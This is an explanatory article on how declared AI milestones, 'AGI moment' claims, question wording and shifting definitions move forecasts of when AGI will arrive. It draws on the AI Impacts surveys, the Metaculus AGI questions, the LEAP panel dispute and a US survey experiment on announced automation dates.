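# How declared AI milestones and "AGI moments" change beliefs about when AGI will arrive

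## What a timeline is, and how a milestone can move it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. An AI timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AI will reach that level or another stated level. The most informative timelines give probabilities for several years, such as a 10% chance of AGI by 2029, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2070. People usually quote only the median forecast, which is the year when the probability reaches 50%. For a group, "median" can also mean the middle forecast when the members' forecasts are sorted by date.

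*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, reports that expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved substantially over five years, from mid-century towards the near term. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power now centre on the 2030s. Over the same years, AI systems passed a series of well-known tests, and prominent people announced that AGI was close or had arrived. Some of the shift in forecasts is surely a response to what the systems did, but some may come from the announcements or from a change in what people mean by AGI.

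A milestone is a specific, observable AI achievement, such as a computer's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997. An "AGI moment" claim is a public statement that a particular system or experience marks the arrival of AGI or a turning point towards it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made one in September 2026, soon after the company announced its model GPT-6 Astra. He said future observers may look back at Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, published by Business Standard, notes that OpenAI did not make this a formal claim in its launch materials. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how something is described or asked about, while the facts stay the same. When the public hears about a milestone and a claim about it at the same time, it is easy to mistake a framing effect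 for a response to the milestone.

AGI has no settled definition, which makes the confusion worse. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that did well in exams but needed constant supervision could fail to meet that standard. Even the simpler definition of matching humans at most tasks leaves open which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum pointed out in *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* Sarma and colleagues add that some forecasters are predicting when the technology will be able to do the work, others when organisations will put it to use, and others when society will have changed as a result. They also warn that definitions don't explain all the disagreement, because people with similar training who use the same data and the same definition still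 reach very different dates.

### Three instruments for recording timelines

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published peer-reviewed work in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of these, 1,714 forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question, with 774 answers, was about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation.

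Half the respondents estimated the probability that the event would happen by each of three fixed years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Their headline year is the year when the average curve crosses 50%, which may not match any respondent's own estimate.

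Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The timing of the surveys also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single event. They ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 wave came after the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's first two Claude models, after two widely signed open letters on AI safety, and after governments in the United States, Britain and the EU had begun to consider regulation. Any change between 2022 and 2023 is a response to all of these together. Asking about nearly the same event in two different ways has also produced answers decades apart.

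Forecasting platforms keep a much finer record. On Metaculus, the best-known one for AGI, forecasters spread their probability over possible dates, revise as often as they like and earn points for accuracy. The site displays the community's combined forecast day by day, so a reader can compare the forecasts before and after a launch. But anyone can participate, as The Decoder reported in its 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The forecasters are volunteers interested in the subject, not a sample drawn from any particular population. Their accuracy on AGI also can't be scored yet, because the main questions are still open and could stay open until the end of the next century. Sarma and colleagues consider this lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's chief weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events that forecasters call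 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

Public polls reach people who would never visit a forecasting site, but they usually ask for much less detail. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, first asked whether AI will ever produce machines that match people at every kind of job. Only respondents who answered yes were asked when, and they chose from six bands ranging from "in less than 1 year" to "in more than 20 years". Someone whose estimate falls from 60 years to 25 stays in the last band, so the poll records no change. The opening question can also shift the average date in the wrong direction. If a dramatic launch persuades people who had said "never" to say "in 18 years", they join the group that gives dates and may push its average later, even though the public as a whole has come to expect more of AI.

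Undefined terms also add noise to survey answers. For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed nationally representative samples of US adults. In a supplementary wave of 1,099 people in mid-2023, the median answer was two years to the first AGI but five years to human-level AI, although specialists often use the two terms for the same thing. The most likely explanation is that many respondents guessed at what "AGI" meant, and a news story that uses the word freely could change that guess.

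### What would settle the two Metaculus questions

Metaculus avoids vague terms by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide when a question counts as answered. It has two long-running questions on AGI, each with four tests. Anthony (2020) posted the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, in January 2020. An early version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* (Metaculus). The harder question, on the "first general AI system", opened that August, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves its wording as of March 2026.

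| | "Weakly general AI" (early wording) | "First general AI system" (March 2026 wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions meant to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences whose ambiguous pronouns take common sense to resolve | Average at least 90% on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many fields |
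| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer to each |
| Game or physical task | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

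One unified system has to pass all four, so a bundle of specialised programs does not qualify. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game. The easier question sets the bar at what a typical college-educated person can do easily, and the harder one at what at least some humans can do.

A bare announcement of AGI cannot close either question. The easier question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that passes the tests, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system can pass them. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The harder question can resolve in the same three ways, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction-market copy of the question that keeps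 an older wording. A company president's claim that AGI has arrived would therefore not count unless it credibly reported that a system could pass the required tests, which include Winograd schemas and a model Ferrari.

Metaculus still listed both questions as open in October 2026, after Brockman's remark. The community's median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system, the harder question. The middle half of the probability on the harder question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Largely the same forecasters, on the same day and with the same news, put the two kinds of "general AI" about three years apart. A headline that "forecasters expect AGI" by one of these dates omits most of the criteria they were forecasting. A system could meet OpenAI's Charter definition through office work alone without resolving the harder question,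 which also requires a robot that can build the car.

Forecasters can also predict the declarations themselves. On Metaculus, RyanBeck (2024) asked *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI*, and in November 2025 the community gave it a 1% chance. Another Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, resolved "no".

### From an event to a changed forecast

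New evidence is the best reason to change a timeline, and how much it should change the timeline can be calculated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, on a definition that she holds fixed. A laboratory then announces a milestone. She thinks the milestone had a 60% chance of happening by now if AGI will arrive by 2030, and a 30% chance if it won't. In 100 possible worlds that match her beliefs, AGI arrives by 2030 in 30, and the milestone happens in 18 of those. It also happens in 21 of the other 70. Now that the milestone has happened, only those 39 worlds are still possible. AGI arrives by 2030 in 18 of them, so her estimate should rise from 30% to about 46%.

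The general rule, Bayes' rule, multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the milestone if AGI is soon ÷ chance of the milestone if it is not)

Here the odds go from 30:70 to 60:70, which is again 46%. Only the ratio between the milestone's probabilities on the two views matters. If she had given the milestone a 60% probability on both views, it would have happened in 18 of the 30 worlds and 42 of the 70, and her estimate would have stayed at 18 out of 60, or 30%. A milestone can therefore surprise the press without changing a careful forecast, if the optimist and the sceptic equally expected it.

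The same arithmetic applies if the milestone doesn't arrive in time. Then 12 of the 30 worlds and 49 of the 70 remain, so her forecast should fall to about 20%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts of 46% and 20% average to her original 30%. Someone who updates on every success but overlooks the milestones that fail to appear will drift towards shorter timelines regardless of when AGI will actually arrive.

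A change in the definition of AGI can move a forecaster's date without any new evidence. Suppose the same forecaster has used "AGI" to mean machines that can do all paid work, including physical work. She gives this a 30% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2036. She also gives a 50% chance by 2030 to machines that can do all the work people do at a computer. After a celebrated launch, the people around her start calling this narrower achievement AGI, and she does too. Her answer for AGI by 2030 rises from 30% to 50%, and her median date moves from 2036 to 2030. This shift is larger than the one the milestone caused, even though she has learned nothing about machines.

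Definitions shift in forecasting questions as well as in conversation. The older text of the harder Metaculus question, preserved on Manifold, required at least 75% in every subject of the Hendrycks question set and a 90% average. The March 2026 wording requires only the average, which makes the test slightly easier to pass. Definitions can also become stricter, as when people stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it, which is known as the AI effect.

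Salience, the prominence of something in people's minds, works through attention. Someone who last thought about her timeline a year ago may revise it in the week of a famous launch to account for twelve months of progress she had ignored. The launch prompted the revision, which may be correct, but supplied little of the evidence for it. Opinion can also run ahead of progress or lag behind it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin observes that moods about AI have swung sharply since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. He gives the example of GPT-5, which he says was squarely on the existing trend in capabilities even though the public considered it a flop.

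People also change their timelines because they trust other people's judgement. An executive at an AI company may have seen models that outsiders have not, so his claim of an "AGI moment" can be evidence. Its strength depends on the ratio above, which here is how much more likely he is to make the claim if AGI is near than if it is not. If he also has a product to sell, he might be almost as likely to make it in either case, and the ratio would be close to one. Peers have less to gain, and Wiblin describes tens of thousands of programmers who reported in December 2025 that AI coding agents had become good enough for significant projects. Reports like these carry weight, but they are not independent when people are reacting to the same model in the same month, and many of them will have read each other's posts before writing their own.

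A group's median forecast can also change when no member changes their own. If five people forecast 2030, 2032, 2036, 2040 and 2045, the median is 2036. If a product launch then attracts two enthusiasts who both forecast 2029, the median drops to 2032. Forecasting platforms are prone to this because their membership grows. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,900 in October 2026, but the count alone doesn't show whether the newcomers are more enthusiastic than the regulars. Surveys can have a similar problem. Grace and colleagues drew respondents from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, though they checked whether this affected opinion and found no notable effect.

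Since several of these routes usually operate together, an account of any episode, from the 1997 chess match to the launch of GPT-6 Astra, needs answers to four questions. What did the system do, and under what conditions? What did people say about it, and who said it? How did recorded forecasts on identically worded questions compare before and after? What else happened at the time that could have changed the forecasts? Without an answer to the last question, a shift in forecasts in the month of a launch does not show that the launch caused it.

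## One milestone in two wordings: the expert surveys

A change in wording can move a group's forecast by decades, even when nothing new has happened in AI. The best evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which put different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups at the same time. The groups have seen the same news and tried the same chatbots, so any difference between their forecasts that is larger than chance would explain comes from the wording.

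### From three answers to one date

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first survey in 2016 and described it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. For the much larger 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 recent authors. They offered $50 for taking part because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. They also kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the subject. About 15% of the people they reached responded.

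Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many of the others probably formed their estimates while answering, so the wording could influence their answers more.

The researchers randomly assign each respondent to forecast either HLMI or the full automation of labour, and to answer in one of two question forms throughout the survey. The fixed-probabilities form uses chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years form asks about the next 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, whereas the last date for most other milestones is 50 years. The 40 got into an earlier survey by mistake, and the researchers kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

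Suppose a respondent believes that the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every 20 years. On the fixed-probabilities form, she should answer 3 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 66 years for 90%. On the fixed-years form, she should answer 29% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. All six answers lie on the same curve, so either form would reveal the same belief.

The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a common way to describe waiting times, to the three answers. The probability that the event has happened starts at zero today, never falls, and approaches 100% in the distant future. One number sets the curve's shape, and another stretches or shrinks it along the time axis. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through all three points exactly, so a computer picks the one with the smallest total squared error. For this respondent, the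 fit is perfect on both forms, and her curve crosses 50% after 20 years.

People rarely have such a curve in mind. A respondent asked directly about the next 20 years may feel that 50% is too bold, and write 15%, 30% and 50% for the three dates. The curve fitted to those answers crosses 50% after about 40 years, twice as long as her earlier forecast, although she has learned nothing new.

The gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. When people wrote "never" on the fixed-probabilities form, Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. Because the researchers average probabilities rather than dates, a person whose curve stays near zero lowers the group's probability for each year only a little. If they averaged dates, one such answer among a thousand would make the group's date about 100,000 years later.

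People with short timelines also dominate the early part of the group's curve when answers are averaged. In 2016 the median answer for a 10% chance of full automation was 50 years, but the average curve reached 10% after 20 years.

### The effect of the question's form

The real 2023 results showed the same inconsistency as the invented respondent's answers. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years after the survey, in 2040, and the fixed-years group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight. Using only one form would have moved that date about seven years earlier or ten years later.

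This is a framing effect in the strict sense, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI. The only difference was whether respondents were given a probability and estimated the year, or were given a year and estimated the probability.

The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues saw effects of the form in all their forecasting questions and in their pilot studies. They estimated that the fixed-probabilities form shortened the predicted time to HLMI by roughly 29%, for example from 40 years to 28, after controlling for gender, citations, seniority and undergraduate region. The evidence for this estimate was modest (p = .044), and region mattered more. The average curve reached 50% after 30 years for people who had been undergraduates in Asia and after 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

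Nobody knows which form gives the more accurate forecast. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in forecasting research, so they average the two. They also don't explain the direction of the effect. One plausible cause is that a doubter can enter a low probability for every year on the fixed-years form, but is still asked on the fixed-probabilities form to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely.

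The effect does not appear in every survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The survey used both forms to ask when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel from its own point of view. AI researchers asked about fixed dates gave a median probability of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those asked about fixed probabilities gave 2050 as the median year for a 50% chance. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the forms (p = .882).

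They do warn that people could not choose "never" on the fixed-probabilities form, which may have made the answers earlier and less reliable. Answers to a separate question show that this problem is serious. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Anyone who believes this can give it at most a 75% chance of ever happening, so they cannot name a year by which it is 90% likely. Yet the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075. AI researchers' median was later, at 2100, though they were less inclined to say "never".

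The event, the dates on the form and the method of fitting curves all differed from those in the AI Impacts surveys, so it is hard to say why one study found a large effect and the other found none. At the least, readers can't correct every survey by subtracting the 17-year difference.

### Tasks and occupations

The form of the question makes a small difference compared with the choice between tasks and occupations. In the 2016 survey, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, and a 50% chance of full automation of labour within 122. Grace and colleagues list the dates for all three surveys:

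| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The later journal version gives 2136 for full automation in the 2016 survey, which makes that gap 75 years.) A gap this large in three separate samples is not due to chance. It could be a framing effect, or the two groups may have forecast different things.

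Read literally, the two definitions should produce similar forecasts. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues therefore call the gap surprising. They add that it would seem to be a framing effect, insofar as the two questions refer to the same event.

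The forecasts put full automation later than HLMI. Reading HLMI as a single system that can do everything, and full automation as many specialised machines, does not explain this order. The definition of full automation allows that reading, since it only requires that for any occupation "machines could be built" to do the work. But many specialised machines should be easier to build than one universal machine, so people who read the questions this way should expect full automation first.

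The objection that tasks and occupations differ is stronger. A researcher may expect machines to manage each thing a nurse does, from measuring blood pressure to updating records, and still doubt that they could do a nurse's job. The job includes noticing what needs doing next and handling work that nobody listed in advance. These are also tasks, and the HLMI definition covers them, but someone who takes "task" to mean a short, well-defined assignment will leave them out.

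Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest several explanations in their 2024 preprint. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the other group may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Before answering, the full-automation group forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Others may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

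The 2016 survey contains some evidence on these explanations. Respondents who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years but the automation of AI researchers in 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. These forecasts conflict, because a machine that beats people at every task would also beat them at AI research. The samples were small, since only 97 people answered the question on full automation that year. Still, the pattern suggests that the gap appears even when the question concerns a single job that respondents know well, so it does not depend on their imagining some obscure last job that resists automation.

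The explanation based on physical work looks weaker. When the 2023 respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare, which involves more physical work, came third (56). Disruption is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. For disruption alone to keep the chance of full automation below 50% until 2116, people would have to expect a lasting breakdown of science in a large share of possible futures.

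Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. An area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This suggests that the HLMI answers fit the respondents' own experience of progress better. But each projection covers only one area, and HLMI would arrive only when the slowest area reached human level.

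None of this evidence can show how much of the gap comes from framing. Random assignment shows that the full-automation questions as a set produced later dates than the HLMI question, but the definition, the opening instruction and the earlier examples all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. A better test would change one at a time, for instance by showing the four occupations to half of the HLMI group. Researchers could also give both questions to the same people and ask them to explain any difference.

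Until someone does this, calling the whole 69-year gap a framing effect overstates the evidence. Respondents who were thinking about adoption, or about the parts of a job that no task list mentions, were forecasting a different event. Someone who reads only the headlines could easily miss this distinction, since either date could appear under "experts predict when AI will outperform humans".

### The dispute over three scenarios

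Researchers cannot measure the effect of a question's wording if they ask it in only one way. This problem was central to a dispute in November 2025 over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, it is a useful assistant but falls short of transforming society. The "moderate" scenario lies in between. Panellists had to predict how the panel would judge, in 2030, which scenario best matched reality.

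Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that panellists could not choose "none of these". She considered even the slow scenario extremely optimistic, because it has AI doing much of the work of research assistants, programmers and travel agents. Panellists who expected far less still had to pick it. She was more concerned about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards figures or examples they have just seen. If even the slow scenario describes impressive machines, all three scenarios may raise expectations.

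The institute replied that the question asked for the best match, so a disappointing 2030 would still count as "slow". It had tried versions that also described current capabilities, but longer questions tire people and introduce errors. It also pointed out that the panel answers many questions, some of which depend much less on a subjective reading of what AI can do. Another defender argued that if the scenarios had strongly anchored panellists, answers about them should not match answers to questions that allowed very low forecasts. He added that panellists gave the slow scenario only 28% on average, and would have given it much more if they had found it far too ambitious.

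Bouchard answered that no result could fail this last test. If the slow scenario had received 95%, a defender could have said that the panellists had seen through the framing. She is right, and the AI Impacts surveys support her. If Grace and colleagues had asked only about HLMI, they could not have told from the answers that a question about occupations would produce a date 69 years later. The institute's earlier research also gives grounds for caution. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. The graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million between versions of the question, and were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples.

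The scenarios could have had a large effect on the panel's answers, but Bouchard could not show how large it was because she had no second version of the LEAP question to compare. Comparing the scenario answers with the same panellists' other answers, as the defender suggested, would be a useful check. Giving a random half of the panel a fourth, much slower scenario would be a better one.

A related complaint did lead to a correction. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but panellists had actually forecast the share of the panel that would choose it. A panellist who was certain that 2030 would look moderate, but expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance of being the panel's majority view. The institute changed its report after Bouchard and titotal pressed the point in *Explaining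 a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An update under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now describes the same answers as showing that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario fits best.

### Using the gap as a yardstick

These differences help put the forecast changes that follow a famous launch in proportion. If one pollster used the fixed-years form in spring and another used the fixed-probabilities form in autumn, their HLMI dates could be 17 years apart even if nobody had changed their mind. A journalist could easily attribute the gap to a product released that summer. If the first pollster had also asked about occupations and the second about tasks, the apparent shift could be several times larger.

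A smaller shift can be better evidence of a change in belief if the wording stays fixed. The HLMI date moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is less than the difference between the two forms of the question. But Grace and colleagues used the same definition and both forms each time, so a difference in form cannot explain the change. Re-interviewing the same people, as researchers did in 2019 with some of the 2016 respondents, also rules out a change in who answered.

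The wording gap used as a yardstick should be smaller when timelines are shorter. In 2023 the gap between HLMI and full automation was 10 years at the 10% mark and 69 years at the 50% mark. But the ratios between the waiting times were similar. Full automation was 3.5 times as far away as HLMI at 10% (14 years against 4) and 3.9 times at 50% (93 against 24). The two ratios were also close to each other within each of the earlier surveys. Wording seems to multiply the wait rather than add a set number of years.

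If the same holds for today's shorter forecasts, the twofold difference between the forms would turn a wait of four years into eight. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is roughly four years away. Metaculus forecasters, who can revise their answers, may be less sensitive to wording. But different wording could easily produce a gap of two or three years between two AGI forecasts.

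## Telling the public a date: a survey experiment with 2,440 Americans

Experts' forecasts can shift by years when the form of a question changes, so a confident statement that AI will replace workers by a particular year might shift the public's expectations too. The political scientists Anil Menon (University of California, Merced) and Baobao Zhang (Syracuse University) tested this in March 2024 by telling three randomly chosen groups of Americans that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and giving a fourth group no date. According to the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses or more supportive of government action.

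### What people read and what they answered

In all three texts, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Respondents also read about the rapid development of generative models such as Claude and ChatGPT, according to the UC Merced news story *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

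Respondents then estimated when their own jobs and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), job retraining, limits on automation, and more funding for AI research.

The 2026 and 2060 groups read about the same kind of threat, so comparing them shows the effect of the date. The control group is harder to interpret. UC Merced describes it as receiving no timeline information, so its members may not have read about AI at all. If they didn't, a difference from the other groups could come from reading about experts and automation rather than from the date.

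The listed questions also don't cover when transformative AI will arrive. The closest are the two about when jobs will be automated. A nurse could accept that the technology will exist in 2026 and still expect to keep her job until 2050, because hospitals are slow to change or because the law requires a human. If her answer about her job doesn't change, she may have rejected the date, or may have believed it but thought it made little difference to nursing.

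### Conflicting accounts of the result

According to the abstract, the three texts together increased concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences. News coverage is inconsistent about which date worried people more. The UC Merced news story first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later says that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* supports the later statement, saying that the 2060 forecast produced more worry about job loss within the next decade than the 2026 forecast did.

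The second version is more likely to be right because it fits the abstract, names a specific group, and the news story includes the researchers' possible explanation for it. If shorter timelines did make people slightly more anxious, the difference was probably too small to distinguish from chance.

A significant effect in the 2060 group alone does not show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. The abstract and the two news accounts give no effect sizes or margins of error, but the sample size gives a rough idea of the precision. Four equal groups would have about 610 people each. If the outcome is the share of people who are worried, and about half of them are, a difference between two groups would have to exceed roughly 5.6 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Combining the three date groups and comparing them with the control group would lower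 the threshold to about 4.6 points.

Suppose worry was 4 points higher than in the control group among people who read "2026", 5 points higher for "2030" and 6 points higher for "2060". Only the 2060 increase passes the 5.6-point threshold for significance. The average increase of 5 points passes the lower threshold for the combined groups, so the pooled effect is also significant. But the 2060 group is only 2 points more worried than the 2026 group, which could easily be chance. These invented figures match the reported pattern for worry, even though the date makes almost no difference in them.

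Another reason for caution is that the study compared three date groups with the control group on eight outcomes, which makes 24 comparisons. Unless the researchers corrected for this, about one comparison would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if the texts had no effect. The pooled increase in concern is therefore better evidence than the result for 2060 alone, and it shows only that reading about automation made people somewhat more concerned.

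The accounts are also inconsistent about whether people changed their expected automation dates. UC Merced says the shorter timelines did not meaningfully alter views on when job losses would occur, but also that respondents who read about generative models predicted automation "somewhat sooner". ScienceBlog says most people didn't change their minds about when automation would affect them, but also that people acknowledged it might come a bit sooner. The abstract doesn't mention expected dates.

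Both statements could be true if the shift was small, and Menon and Zhang's statement that people "don't dramatically revise their expectations" allows for that. None of the accounts includes a finding that people told "2026" gave earlier dates than people told "2060", the comparison that would show whether the announced year mattered. If people had simply adopted the date they read, the two groups' answers would have differed by 34 years, and the researchers would hardly have called the public's expectations "remarkably stable".

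### What people expected beforehand

A forecast can't move someone's expected date much earlier if she already expects AI very soon. In a mid-2023 survey of US adults by Anthis and colleagues, the median estimate for AGI among people who gave a date was two years away, which suggests that many Americans did expect it very soon. A respondent with that view would have expected AGI around 2025, so reading a forecast of 2026 nine months later would not have alarmed her and might even have seemed like a short delay.

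This could explain why the 2026 text had so little effect, but it makes the 2060 result harder to understand. A person who expects AGI in 2025 and then reads that experts expect it in 2060 should feel relieved. If most respondents expected AGI that early, worry should have fallen in the 2060 group, but according to the news accounts, it rose.

The two-year median is also a poor guide to what the whole public believed. It leaves out people who gave no date, and Anthis and colleagues did not define AGI for respondents, though they did define robots, large language models and sentience. They defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In 2023, the median forecast for sentient AI was five years. About 19% of respondents in the main 2023 wave thought that some AI was already sentient, so they had no future arrival date that could move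 earlier.

Yet a population's forecasts can change even when the median is already short. Anthis and colleagues put the same questions to new samples of US adults in late 2021 and spring 2023. They found that the median forecast for sentient AI was five years both times, but that forecasts had become significantly shorter overall. The median can stay the same while other answers change, for example if people who would have said 50 years now say 20. The comparison covers about 18 months of news, so it can't isolate any one cause.

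The survey of the Swedish public, *When Will AI Transform Society?*, gives a very different picture. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 responded. Most of them (71.6%) said that AI would not lead to machines that match people at every kind of job. The study counts these answers as "never" and includes them in the percentages:

| Expected development | Within 5 years | 6–10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Never |
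|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 4.8% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| AI causes a very large rise in unemployment | 9.0% | 18.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| Superintelligent AI escapes human control | 3.1% | 6.4% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

The median Swede therefore expected that human-level AI would never arrive. Among the 28% who gave a date, the median was 11 to 15 years. The abstract of *When Will AI Transform Society?* says that people expected AGI to be more than 20 years away, but only 5.4% chose that answer.

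The Swedish and American figures can't be combined into one estimate of what people believed before Menon and Zhang's experiment, because the surveys differ in country, year, wording and how they treat people who expect nothing to happen. The Swedish researchers suspect that asking about jobs made their respondents more sceptical, as it seems to have done with experts. Oddly, more Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that could do every job as well as a person (28%). Films may have made superintelligence easier to imagine than a machine that can do every job.

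If many Americans shared the Swedish view, Menon and Zhang's respondents had plenty of room to change their minds. A weak response from someone who thinks human-level AI will never arrive would show resistance, because she could have been persuaded to give any date. If she already expected it in two years, the same response would mean only that she had heard nothing new. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask for people's dates before showing them the text, then compare those who started with early dates, late dates and none. Menon and Zhang surveyed each person once and acknowledge that their survey can't track changes in individuals' views.

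The Swedish table suggests another reason the dates mattered so little. About 41% of respondents expected AI to cause a very large rise in unemployment, but only 28% expected it to do every job. Many people evidently think AI could threaten employment long before it matches humans at everything, or without ever doing so. Their worry about work doesn't depend on a date for AGI, so changing the date shouldn't affect that worry much.

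### Is a near date less believable?

Menon and Zhang based their study on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. This suggests that a threat two years away should feel more pressing than one 36 years away, but the experiment did not find this. The researchers suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim that AI was about to transform work.

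This explanation works best for people who had never taken automation seriously. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 10% chance that machines will ever replace her. She reads that experts expect it by 2026, looks around her school and dismisses the forecast, so her estimate stays at 10%. If she had read 2060 instead, she might have found the forecast plausible and raised her estimate to 25%, so the later date would have worried her more.

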